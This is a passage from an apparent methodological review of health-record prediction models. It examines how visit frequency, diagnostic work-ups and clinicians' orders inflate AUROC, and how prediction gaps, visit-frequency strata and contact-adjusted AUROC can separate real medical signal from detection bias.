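The two binned-count models and the summary model are baselines that used the same blood results as the transformer but discarded some or all of the information about their order. The summary model also had the number of testing days and the time since each test, so its score reflects both contact with healthcare and the results themselves. Its AUROC was 0.002 lower than the transformer's for complications with at least 60 cases in the test data, and 0.038 lower for those with 10 to 24. For common complications, the exact sequence of results added almost nothing beyond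 the summary.

Some blood tests may have been part of the work-up that led to the diagnosis. To check for this, Lübberstedt and colleagues used a prediction gap, leaving out cases recorded within 90 days of the last blood results. The AUROC stayed at 0.70 for death but fell by 0.030 for myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone marrow disorders, and by 0.062 for bacterial infections. For type 2 diabetes it fell from 0.65 to 0.589, with a margin of error from 0.512 (barely above chance) to 0.667. Not all of the loss was due to the work-up, because excluding a patient's early infection could also remove a later one, so the check excluded some people with repeated infections.

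The transformer did less well outside Munich. Its mean AUROC was 0.626 on MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital, and 0.618 on CoMMpass, a US registry of people with newly diagnosed myeloma. The summary model scored 0.626 and 0.580 on the same datasets. The AUROC for kidney disease fell from 0.74 in Munich to 0.69 on MIMIC-IV, while the AUROC for fungal infections fell much further, from 0.75 to 0.56. Lübberstedt and colleagues point to differences between German and American coding rules and between the patients, since MIMIC-IV covers acute hospital admissions. Differences in when hospitals order blood tests could also have contributed.

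Patients who have more tests also give doctors more chances to record a complication, and the contact-only score of 0.649 shows that testing patterns and recorded complications are related. This casts doubt on the researchers' argument that errors in the recorded diagnoses are largely independent of the blood results and would therefore make the measured AUROC too low. The score alone can't show how much of the relationship is due to detection, because sicker patients also have more tests.

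All these patients were being treated for a serious cancer at a hospital that took blood at nearly every visit. The study also excluded 279 patients with sparse results and required at least 100 days of documented follow-up, so we can learn little from it about people who seldom see a doctor. The contact-only model used only a few weeks of blood tests, so it could not distinguish people who had needed care for years from people who had just become ill. A version with a longer history might have scored higher.

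### Models trained on millions of records

Many large models of health records are not compared with a baseline that uses only patients' contact with care. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained a model called Delphi-2M on the diagnosis histories of 402,799 UK Biobank participants to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Its AUROC averaged about 0.76 among people of the same sex and similar age, and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. A single HbA1c value predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M did. Delphi-2M predicted better than disease rates by age and sex, so diagnosis histories help. But people with many earlier diagnoses have usually also seen many doctors, and a comparison with age and sex cannot show how much of the improvement comes from illness and how much from contact with care.

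Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, compared their model, RAVEN, with stronger baselines. They had records of about 1.29 million patients from NYU Langone Health in New York, and trained RAVEN to predict what would appear in a patient's record at the next visit. They then used it to predict first diagnoses of seven conditions, leaving out diagnoses within a year of the index date. The baseline models received age, sex, race and ethnicity, along with the number of visits and codes so far and in the past 30, 90 and 180 days. The baselines are not contact-only models, because they also include personal details and counts of different types of code.

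Among people aged 45 and over, RAVEN predicted heart failure within two years with an AUROC of 0.810, compared with 0.739 for the best baseline. Age accounts for some of the baseline's score, so the researchers also compared the models within groups of the same sex and similar age. In these groups, age can contribute less to the ranking, and the baseline relies more on counts of visits and codes.

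| Group | RAVEN | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 40–60 | 0.788 | 0.666 |
| Women aged 60–70 | 0.771 | 0.641 |
| Women aged 70–80 | 0.706 | 0.590 |
| Men aged 40–60 | 0.771 | 0.655 |
| Men aged 60–70 | 0.721 | 0.620 |
| Men aged 70–80 | 0.689 | 0.616 |

Counts therefore seem to predict recorded heart failure moderately well, and RAVEN predicts it considerably better. Across all the diseases and time periods that allowed this comparison, RAVEN beat the best baseline in 73 of 88 groups. The exceptions included five-year predictions of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease common in smokers. For these, a baseline had the higher AUROC in three of the four groups aged 60 to 80, although the margins of error overlapped.

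Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues conclude that RAVEN's results are not due to shortcuts based on demographics or on who was in the study. Their comparison with the baselines supports the narrower claim that RAVEN uses information beyond simple totals. A model with the full sequence of visits could still detect finer patterns of contact, such as a cluster of appointments after a long gap. Because the outcomes are first recorded diagnoses, both RAVEN and the baselines could also gain from predicting who would be examined.

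Another approach is to add a measure of contact with healthcare to both models and see whether the more complex one still predicts better. Ledebur, Devetak and Klimek (2026) did this with Austrian hospital records in *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden*. They trained a transformer on the hospital stays of 7.4 million patients between 1997 and 2009. It turned each patient's history into 32 numbers. A second model used these numbers, with age and sex, to predict whether, within five years, the patient would die in hospital or receive a diagnosis in a second group of diseases new to their record. The comparison model used age, sex and the Elixhauser score, a standard summary of 31 groups of illnesses.

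The transformer-based model had an AUROC of 0.726, and the comparison model had 0.722. Adding the number of days since the last hospital admission to both models raised these to 0.729 and 0.724. The transformer's small advantage therefore did not come only from detecting who had been in hospital recently.

Ledebur and colleagues didn't add the number of earlier stays, which might have mattered more. They compared people of similar age, sex and Elixhauser-based risk, sorting them by how much higher the transformer-based risk was. Those in the top fifth had averaged 5.1 hospital visits, against 3.2 in the bottom fifth, and were more likely to have the outcome (60.6% compared with 48.6%). They may have been sicker in ways the Elixhauser score misses, or they may have kept returning to hospital, giving doctors more chances to record new diseases. The researchers acknowledge that some of this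 surveillance effect may remain.

The choice of patients also limits the result. The prediction study included only people with at least one hospital encounter in the five years after the index date. This rule used information that nobody would have when making a prediction, and it excluded everyone who stayed out of hospital during those years, whether they were healthy or had an illness that no hospital had recorded.

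## Is the model detecting the disease or the doctor's suspicion of it?

People tend to see doctors more often shortly before a diagnosis. Someone with a new symptom makes an appointment, the doctor orders tests and refers the patient to a specialist, and a scan or biopsy confirms the diagnosis. Most of these steps leave entries in the record before the diagnosis code appears. A model that makes its prediction during this work-up can be right because a doctor already suspects the disease.

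### The burst of care before a diagnosis

*High Health Care Utilization Preceding Diagnosis With Juvenile Idiopathic Arthritis* compared 10,021 children who had this long-lasting joint inflammation with healthy children. In the year before diagnosis, the children with arthritis had a median of ten contacts with care, while the healthy children had four. Of the children with arthritis, 3.8% had no contact, compared with 18.4% of the healthy children.

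The timing is clearer in pancreatic cancer, which doctors usually find late. In *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*, Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023) counted the diagnosis codes that 23,985 Danish patients and 3,869 US veterans received before their cancer diagnosis. Dividing these totals by the number of patients gives the average number of codes per patient in three months.

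| Time before the cancer diagnosis | Denmark | US veterans |
|---|---|---|
| 6–12 months | 0.8 | 12.7 |
| 3–6 months | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| 0–3 months | 4.0 | 32.4 |

The Danish figures are lower partly because they come from a hospital register that leaves out general practice.

This burst differs from a lifelong habit of seeing doctors. Suppose the woman with an HbA1c of 7.2%, who was first tested in March and diagnosed in April, had already seen her doctor every month for years. Long before anyone thought of diabetes, those visits would have set her apart from people who seldom see a doctor. The March test was new, and her doctor ordered it because they suspected diabetes. A model with an index date of 1 April could use both the visits and the test, but its warning would come after the doctor had started looking.

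### Records of doctors' decisions

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) used the term "clinician-initiated data" for entries that exist because a clinician made a decision, such as a prescription, a referral or a non-routine test. Test results are not clinician-initiated, because they depend on the patient's body. If a model predicts a heart attack because a doctor ordered a troponin test, that doctor learns nothing new from the prediction.

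The researchers tested how well a model could predict from such data, using hospital bills from 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. A bill lists what staff did, but not what they found. One patient's first-day bill included a heart tracing, a heart ultrasound, two troponin tests, aspirin and heparin, and most doctors could guess from this list that staff suspected a heart attack. The researchers trained a model on the first day's charges, plus personal details and facts known at admission. They compared its AUROC with published scores from models that used full records, including notes, vital signs and test results.

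| Outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The comparison is loose because the published models came from a different group of 216,221 patients at two hospitals. The model trained on charges also had less than a full day of data for many patients, which probably lowered its scores. Still, using a list of doctors' actions, it predicted these outcomes almost as well as the models that used the full record. Unlike a contact-only model, it had the names of the tests and drugs, so it could use doctors' opinions about what was wrong as well as how often they saw the patient.

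Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues point out a practical danger. A doctor might order a test for a serious condition, get a normal result and rule the condition out. A model that relies on the order would still rate the patient as high-risk, and the doctor might then order more tests to find out why.

### Sepsis before and after doctors act

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that hospital staff try to treat within hours. Epic Systems, a US company that sells health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model gave each inpatient a risk score from 0 to 100, and one of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis.

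*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The researchers took each patient's highest score before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they treated as the first sign that staff suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

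| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before staff acted, the model was no better than chance. Of the patients it flagged, 5% had sepsis, about the same as the share of all stays with sepsis.

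The Epic model also had less data at the earlier cut-off. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file at the first sign of suspicion and 79 on meeting the criteria. To separate the effect of less data from reliance on doctors' decisions, Kamran and colleagues built a simpler model from vital signs, nursing scores, personal details and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 at the later cut-off to 0.51 at the earlier one, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the Epic model's fall could therefore have happened to any model that had to predict earlier, but the larger drop suggests that it also relied on doctors' orders.

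Using each patient's highest score may have pushed the last AUROC below 0.5. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, so the model had little time to give them a high score. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, and a single high score at any time could rank one of them above a patient with sepsis.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for scores before the first sign of suspicion. The new model's correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff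 acted, depending on the health system. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

Two features of the study by Wong and colleagues may make the new model look better than it is on the ward. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody suspected were counted as not having it. They also used each patient's highest score when they compared the model with doctors. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the new version had an AUROC of 0.86 in 31,951 hospital stays when they used the highest score, but 0.62 when they judged every score separately.

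The formal start of sepsis, when a patient first meets the definition, is a late marker. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met a widely used definition of sepsis. A model can therefore predict the formal start several hours ahead and still be no earlier than the doctor's decision to treat.

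### How to test with a prediction gap

Kamran and colleagues could use orders to find when staff began to suspect the disease. For most diseases the record doesn't show this moment clearly, so researchers leave out data or events from a fixed period before diagnosis, called a prediction gap.

They first choose several gaps, for example 0, 3, 6 and 12 months. The longest should exceed the time that a work-up usually takes.

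They can then remove either the data or the events inside each gap. To remove data, they delete everything recorded in, say, the three months before each diagnosis. They must do the same for non-cases, counting back from a comparable date, or the model could identify the cases by the blank months at the end of their records. To remove events, they keep the inputs and exclude patients diagnosed within three months after the index date. Counting these patients as non-cases would be wrong because they have the disease.

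Next, researchers decide whether to retrain the model. Scoring the existing model again, as Kamran and colleagues did, shows how much it depends on the period before diagnosis. Retraining it at each gap shows how well a model can predict from earlier data alone. The existing model often scores lower than a retrained one because it may put most of its weight on codes that are now missing.

Finally, they plot performance against the length of the gap, with the margin of error and the number of cases at each point. It helps to show both the AUROC and how many of the highest-risk patients have the disease, because the two can change by very different amounts.

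Placido and colleagues trained models on the sequence of hospital diagnosis codes of 6.2 million Danish patients to predict pancreatic cancer within three years. The best model had an AUROC of 0.879 when the training data included codes right up to the cancer diagnosis. When they left out codes from the last 3, 6 and 12 months before the diagnosis, the best AUROC was 0.843, 0.829 and 0.827, respectively. Most of the drop came from removing the last three months of codes, and extending the exclusion from six months to 12 made almost no difference.

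Hospitals could scan only a few people, and the model's accuracy among those it ranked highest fell much more than the drop from 0.879 to 0.843 suggests. Placido and colleagues considered a programme that would follow the 1,000 people at highest risk out of a million, using predictions for the next year in people aged 50 or over. About 320 of the 1,000 would have developed the cancer when there was no gap, compared with about 70 when there was a three-month gap. The model had ranked many patients highly because of codes from the last months, including jaundice, weight loss, abdominal pain and even tumours of the digestive organs. Doctors would already have been investigating many of these people. Placido and colleagues treat 70 as a conservative estimate of how many the model would newly identify.

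### Why a steep fall is ambiguous

A steep fall in performance as the gap between the model's data and the diagnosis lengthens shows that the model relied on information from shortly before the diagnosis. It doesn't show whether that information came from a doctor's suspicion or from symptoms that nobody had yet understood.

For example, suppose that half of the people with a cancer have a code for jaundice in the three months before diagnosis, that 1% of everyone else has one, and that the record contains no other clue. A model that flags jaundice has an AUROC of 0.745 with no gap and 0.50 with a three-month gap. Both values are the same whether doctors had already ordered a scan for every patient with jaundice, which would make the model useless, or had not yet thought of cancer, in which case the model could save lives.

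The right gap therefore depends on the model's purpose. *Evaluation of trajectory analysis for disease risk assessment* (Pollington, Denaxas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 62 studies and distinguished between finding a disease that is present but undiagnosed and estimating the risk of a future one. Early symptoms are legitimate evidence for finding undiagnosed disease, and a long gap would exclude them.

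Detecting dementia can be hard to separate from detecting a doctor's suspicion of it, because the disease develops over years or decades. Earlier studies have predicted it from data ending 0 to 10 years before diagnosis, most often one year, according to *Predicting the onset of Alzheimer’s disease and related dementia*. *The role of noninfectious comorbidities*, a Finnish study of infections and dementia, looked back as far as 21 years but left out diagnoses from the last year before the dementia diagnosis, because doctors may record dementia late. A one-year gap probably removes most of the work-up for dementia, but not the effects of the disease itself, which may have been causing falls or missed appointments for longer.

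Longer gaps also leave fewer cases, and often different ones. *Identification of patients at risk for pancreatic cancer in a 3-year timeframe* could include only patients with at least three years of records before the diagnosis, which would exclude someone whose first visit to the health system was for jaundice. In the Munich study of cancer complications, leaving out early infections also removed some people with later ones. Researchers can limit this problem by comparing all the gaps on the same patients, using only those with enough data for the longest gap.

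Jin, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PANCDetect*, trained a model on US insurance claims from 113,518 cases of pancreatic cancer and five comparison patients per case, of similar age and the same sex and region. They deleted all records in a gap before diagnosis, or before the end of the observation period for comparison patients, and varied its length from 6 to 60 months. The AUROC fell slowly, from 0.812 with a six-month gap to 0.735 with a 60-month gap. Type 2 diabetes and diseases of the pancreas remained the most important inputs throughout, while abdominal pain dropped out of the top ten by 60 months. This fits a model that uses both early symptoms, which matter less as the gap grows, and lasting risk factors. Because the shortest gap was six months, we can't tell from these results how much the final work-up would have added.

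Their results from the University of Michigan are harder to interpret. The original model's AUROC there was 0.711 with a six-month gap and 0.584 with a 60-month gap. Retraining it on Michigan patients and adding laboratory results raised these to 0.927 and 0.835. But many Michigan patients with pancreatic cancer had come by referral, so the typical one had only about a year of records, compared with a median of five years for all Michigan patients in the study. A 60-month gap would leave most of these cases with no data at all, so the 0.835 probably describes a small and unusual group. The retrained model may also have learned that a short record at a referral hospital is a sign of cancer.

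Performance can also change little when the prediction is made earlier. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection*, Park, Pang and colleagues (2025) predicted eight cancers from conditions in the records of All of Us participants, one year and three years before diagnosis. From one year to three, the AUROC fell from 0.697 to 0.655 for pancreatic cancer and from 0.810 to 0.794 for breast cancer. For stomach cancer it rose from 0.590 to 0.637, though the margins of error were wide. A diagnostic work-up rarely lasts a year, so these models were using something longer-lasting, which could be risk factors for cancer or a habit of seeing doctors.

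### Why a gap does not correct for frequent visitors

A prediction gap removes what changed shortly before the diagnosis. If researchers delete the last 12 months from the record of the woman with diabetes, the March test order disappears, but her monthly visits from earlier years remain.

The 10,000-person example has no burst of visits, so deleting months of inputs reduces the bias only as fast as people change their habits. If everyone keeps the same habits, the model that uses only visit frequency has an AUROC of 0.65 against recorded diagnoses and 0.50 against the true disease, however many months the researchers delete. If a fifth of each group switches habits every year, the AUROC against recorded diagnoses is 0.59 with a one-year gap, 0.55 with two years and 0.53 with three.

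Removing events instead of data can give a different answer. Suppose the patients in each group keep making their one or six visits every year and nobody else falls ill. If researchers exclude everyone diagnosed in the first year and count the diagnoses made in the second, the AUROC of the visit-frequency model falls from 0.65 to 0.53, because doctors have already found most of the cases among frequent visitors. A researcher could wrongly attribute this fall to the removal of a work-up, although the example doesn't contain one.

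Long-term differences of this kind appear in some real data. In *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025) left out the last three months before diagnosis and reached an AUROC of 0.822 for pancreatic cancer within three years among US veterans. In their development data, patients with cancer had a median of 195 diagnosis events, compared with 82 for the others, even though the cancer patients' records covered slightly fewer years. The burst of codes just before diagnosis can explain only part of this difference, since the veterans in Placido and colleagues' study averaged about 32 codes in the last three months. Some of the rest must reflect real illness, because diabetes and pancreatitis bring people to the doctor and also raise the risk of pancreatic cancer.

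Placido and colleagues' Danish patients show no such difference. Patients with cancer had a median of 18 codes over 17 years, and all patients had a median of 22 codes over 23 years, about one code a year in both cases.

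## How is performance stratified by visit frequency, and what do the strata show?

A prediction gap does not remove the effect of patients' long-standing visiting habits. To see how much a model depends on those habits, researchers can sort patients into strata with similar numbers of visits and test the model separately in each one. Visit frequency helps the model much less within a stratum because it varies little between patients there.

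### Sorting patients by contact

Researchers have to stop counting visits at the index date. Suppose two women each saw a doctor twice in the year before it, and one then receives a diabetes diagnosis and comes back every month for monitoring. If the researcher counts visits over the whole record, the monitoring visits put her in the top stratum and leave the other woman in the bottom one, so the strata sort people partly by outcome.

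Counting visits over a fixed period before the index date, such as one or two years, gives everyone the same time to accumulate them. *Detection Bias in EHR-Based Research on Clinical Exposures and Dementia* counted encounters in the year before follow-up began and split participants at the median. Dividing all visits by the length of the record can greatly inflate the visit rate when records are short. For example, someone whose whole record is two visits a week apart has a rate of about 100 a year.

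Cut points for visit frequency chosen at one hospital may not suit another. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025), which tested six large pretrained models, measured frequency as the number of days per year of observation with a visit, diagnosis, procedure, observation or laboratory test. Patients at Columbia University's medical centre in New York averaged 118 such days a year, and patients in a set of Stanford records averaged 29. A patient with 60 days a year would therefore be a frequent visitor at Stanford but below average at Columbia.

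Distinct days with a visit are a good unit for measuring visit frequency, because one appointment can leave a dozen entries in the record. Counting diagnosis codes groups patients by how ill they are as much as by how often they are seen. Counting planned and emergency visits separately can also help, since check-ups and screening depend more on habit and access, while emergency visits depend more on illness. Record length is worth checking separately, because it distinguishes a patient who joined the clinic last month from one who joined ten years ago and never comes.

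Researchers should set the cut points using the training data, before they see any test results, so that they can't try several and keep the ones that make the model look best. Three to five strata are usually enough, and people with no visits may need their own. Equal-sized strata are often impossible because many patients have the same low visit count. Yoon, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *PaReGTA*, planned three strata for their migraine patients but for this reason ended up with two, 1–7 visits and 8 or more. They took the cut point from the test data, though without looking at outcomes.

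### What to report for each stratum

For each stratum, a full report gives the number of people and cases, recorded prevalence, AUROC, calibration, sensitivity, and specificity (the share of non-cases that the model does not flag). Every figure needs a margin of error. If the clinic will use one threshold for everyone, the researchers should use it in every stratum, because choosing the best threshold for each would hide a failure that patients would experience.

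TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist for prediction model studies, calls for performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic ones. *Translational Gaps in Graph Transformers for Longitudinal EHR Prediction* (2026) recommends reporting performance by number of visits. It appraises a heart failure model whose developers had excluded patients with fewer than two visits, and also recommends that researchers vary this minimum and compare the excluded patients with the included ones.

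### How the pooled AUROC splits into pairs

The pooled AUROC is calculated on all patients together. Some of its pairs of a case and a non-case come from the same stratum and others from two different strata. If g is the stratum of the case and h the stratum of the non-case, then:

Pooled AUROC = sum over all g and h of (share of cases in g) × (share of non-cases in h) × AUROC(g, h)

Here AUROC(g, h) is the probability that the model ranks a random case from stratum g above a random non-case from stratum h. When g and h are the same, it is the ordinary AUROC within that stratum. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of how unequal testing distorts training labels, gives this formula for two groups.

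In the 10,000-person example, the six-visit group contains 369 of the 469 recorded cases (78.7%) and 4,631 of the 9,531 non-cases (48.6%). The model that uses only visit frequency ranks every frequent visitor above every infrequent visitor and gives everyone in the same group the same rank.

| Case | Non-case | Share of pairs | Share ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six visits | One visit | 40.4% | 100% |
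| One visit | Six visits | 10.4% | 0% |
| Six visits | Six visits | 38.2% | 50% |
| One visit | One visit | 11.0% | 50% |

The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.404 + 0.191 + 0.055 = 0.65, while the AUROC inside each stratum is 0.50. The model scores above chance only because, in pairs of one frequent and one infrequent visitor, the frequent visitor is the case four times as often as the infrequent one.

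In other fields, too, AUROC can be higher overall than within strata. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) constructs a map with more points on one side than the other. Horizontal position predicts where points are common with an AUROC of 0.73 on the whole map, but only 0.47 and 0.50 within its two parts.

A pooled AUROC can also be lower than the AUROC in every stratum. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) notes that this happens when a model ranks well within each group but inconsistently across groups. For example, a model might add risk for every recorded complaint, however minor, in a population where frequent visitors are no more likely to get the diagnosis. It would then rank many healthy frequent visitors above ill people who seldom see a doctor.

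### A contact-adjusted AUROC

Researchers often want one number that leaves out the comparisons between strata. The contact-adjusted AUROC is the mean of the AUROCs inside the strata, weighted by the share of cases in each:

Contact-adjusted AUROC = sum over all g of (share of cases in g) × AUROC(g, g)

The covariate-adjusted AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random case above a random non-case from the same visit-frequency stratum. The biostatisticians Janes and Pepe introduced the general method in 2009, for any characteristic that affects a test's results. An ROC curve plots the share of cases flagged against the share of non-cases flagged at every threshold. *ROCnReg* (2020), which describes software for the method, defines the covariate-adjusted ROC curve as an average of the curves at each value of the characteristic, weighted by how common that value is among people with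 the disease. The adjusted curve also shows the share of cases the model would flag if each stratum had its own threshold, set so that the model flags the same share of non-cases in every stratum.

The visit-frequency model has a contact-adjusted AUROC of 0.50. To see what the measure does with a model that contains medical information, suppose that everyone in the example also has a blood test on file from before the index date. The result is high in 60% of ill people and 20% of well people, regardless of how often they visit. Suppose also that everyone keeps the same visiting habits, and that a model knows both the test result and the visit group. If it gives each person the rate of recorded diagnosis among similar people, it produces four risks:

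- 18.4% for frequent visitors with a high result
- 5.0% for rare visitors with a high result
- 3.9% for frequent visitors with a normal result
- 1.1% for rare visitors with a normal result

This model has a pooled AUROC of 0.76 against recorded diagnoses. Its AUROC is 0.68 among rare visitors and 0.69 among frequent ones, giving a contact-adjusted AUROC of 0.69. Against the true disease, its AUROC is 0.70. The adjusted figure is close to this because the disease is equally common in both groups, and slightly lower because some of the recorded non-cases have undiagnosed disease.

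*ROCnReg* warns that a pooled curve can mislead in this way even when a test is equally accurate at every value of the characteristic. When accuracy differs, *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) recommends reporting the separate curves first. The adjusted score weights each group by its share of recorded cases, and frequent visitors supply 79% of those cases in the example, so a model that was useless for rare visitors could still have a respectable adjusted score.

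### One threshold, unequal sensitivity

Judging by its AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.69, the model with the blood test seems to work about equally well in both strata. Suppose a clinic follows up everyone with a predicted risk above 10%.

| | One-visit group | Six-visit group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 369 | 469 |
| Recorded prevalence | 2.0% | 7.4% | 4.7% |
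| Average predicted risk | 2.0% | 7.4% | 4.7% |
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 60% | 47% |
| Specificity | 100% | 79% | 90% |

Only frequent visitors with a high result have a risk above 10%, so the clinic would follow up 24% of frequent visitors and no rare visitors. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) explains that each group's AUROC averages performance over cut-offs that depend on that group's own scores, but a single policy uses one cut-off, which falls at a different point in each group's scores.

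Calibration within strata can also mislead. The model in the table looks perfectly calibrated because it has learned the recorded rates. Without the visit group, using only the blood test, the model predicts an average risk of 4.7% in both strata. Compared with the recorded rates, this overestimates the risk of rare visitors by more than half and underestimates that of frequent visitors. But the true prevalence is 10% in both strata, so lowering the rare visitors' predictions to match the record would make them less accurate.

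The diabetes model that Zink and colleagues built shows this pattern in real data. Its AUROC did not differ significantly between people with good and poor access to care, but its sensitivity did. The groups were based on survey answers, not visit counts. In the previous year, 42.9% of participants had struggled to afford care and 34.6% had delayed it. After adjustment for age, participants with access problems were more likely to report 14 of the 15 most common conditions. On average, they reported 2.0 illnesses missing from their records, compared with 1.7 among participants without access problems.

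Among participants who reported depression, 64% of those with access problems had no record of it, compared with 60% of the others. After adjusting for the type of condition, Zink and colleagues found that poor access lowered the chance that an illness appeared in the record by about one percentage point, or two if they searched only the past year, a lookback window that many prediction models use.

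The regression model used two years of records, including conditions, test results, and the numbers of procedures and medications. Its overall AUROC was 0.754. At its single threshold, sensitivity was 57.0% among people who had delayed care and 66.4% among those without access problems.

Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, fell by up to 3.6 points. If that figure and the 9.4-point drop in sensitivity both describe the people who had delayed care, the model's specificity for them was about 2 points higher. Missing diagnoses would lower sensitivity and raise specificity if they reduced the scores of both ill and well people, so that fewer crossed the threshold.

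Lower scores probably don't explain the whole pattern, though. Under the bell-curve formula, a uniform drop in scores large enough to cut sensitivity from 66.4% to 57.0% would raise specificity by about 8 points. The observed rise of 2 points fits an AUROC of about 0.71 in the delayed-care group, slightly worse than the overall 0.754. With only about 310 new cases in the study, a difference of 0.04 would be hard to detect, so "no significant difference" doesn't mean the model ranked patients equally well in both groups. Chance could also have produced the gap in sensitivity. If two groups have 100 cases each, the margin of error on a difference like this is about 13 points either way.

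Zink and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding an indicator of standard access to the model left the AUROC unchanged and raised sensitivity slightly for people who had delayed care. Adding the illnesses that participants reported themselves worked better and closed most of the gap between the groups. This suggests that the record lacked useful information about people with poor access. However, most clinics don't have such a survey.

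### When the AUROC falls inside the strata

The AUROC can be lower inside the strata than in the pooled data because of detection bias, but also because sick people visit more. In the version of the 10,000-person example where frequent visitors are three times as likely to be ill, the visit-frequency model's AUROC against the true disease falls from 0.64 in the whole population to 0.50 inside each stratum, without any detection bias. The fall in the original example was almost the same, from 0.65 to 0.50.

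Stratifying by visit frequency can also lower the AUROC of a model that doesn't use visits. People who visit about equally often tend to be similarly ill, so each stratum covers a narrower range of risk and its members are harder to rank. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* describes the same effect in maps, where the AUROC often falls when researchers restrict the analysis to a smaller, more uniform area.

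The bell-curve model shows how large this effect can be. With d₁ for contact, d₂ for test results and r for their correlation, as before, the distance for test results among people with identical contact scores becomes:

d = (d₂ − r × d₁) ÷ √(1 − r²)

Suppose that healthcare contact alone has an AUROC of 0.65 and test results alone have an AUROC of 0.70. If the two are uncorrelated, test results still have an AUROC of 0.70 among people with the same amount of contact. If their correlation is 0.5, that AUROC falls to 0.65. The calculation is the same whether contact predicts the recorded outcome because it reflects illness or because it leads to detection, so a researcher can't tell from the size of the fall which one is responsible.

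If the condition is hard to miss, such as a hip fracture, a drop in performance within the strata is more likely to reflect illness. If it is mild or silent, and its recorded prevalence rises steeply with visit frequency, detection is a more likely explanation. Neither sign is conclusive, because many silent diseases, such as high blood pressure, often occur alongside others that do bring people to the doctor, such as diabetes.

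### When the strata match the pooled score

If the contact-adjusted AUROC is close to the pooled one, the model gains little from telling the strata apart. In a real example, Yoon and colleagues used All of Us records to classify 39,088 migraine patients by whether they had ever received a code for chronic migraine without aura. Their model converts each visit into text, which a language model turns into numbers for a classifier. They tested it on 7,818 patients.

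| | 1–7 visits | 8 or more visits | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,244 | 2,574 | 7,818 |
| Recorded cases | 601 | 948 | 1,549 |
| Recorded prevalence | 11.5% | 36.8% | 19.8% |
| AUROC | 0.927 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 88.7% | 92.3% |

Applying the formulas to the counts gives an AUROC of 0.68 for a model that uses only a patient's stratum, so visit frequency has some predictive value. But the contact-adjusted AUROC of Yoon and colleagues' model is 0.943, only 0.007 below the pooled AUROC, so most of its performance comes from ranking patients within each stratum.

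The accuracy row would give the wrong impression about which patients the model works better for. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, so it depends heavily on prevalence. Predicting that nobody is a case would be correct for 89% of patients with few visits and 63% of those with many. The model improves on this by 6 percentage points for patients with few visits and 26 for those with many.

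The study is less reassuring for two reasons. Yoon and colleagues counted visits over the whole record, including any after the first chronic migraine code, so the diagnosis may have led to some of the visits. The visits they counted were mainly dates with a migraine diagnosis, and each gave a doctor another chance to enter the chronic code. The upper stratum is also very wide. Its median patient had 20 visits, and one patient in the test group had 1,123.

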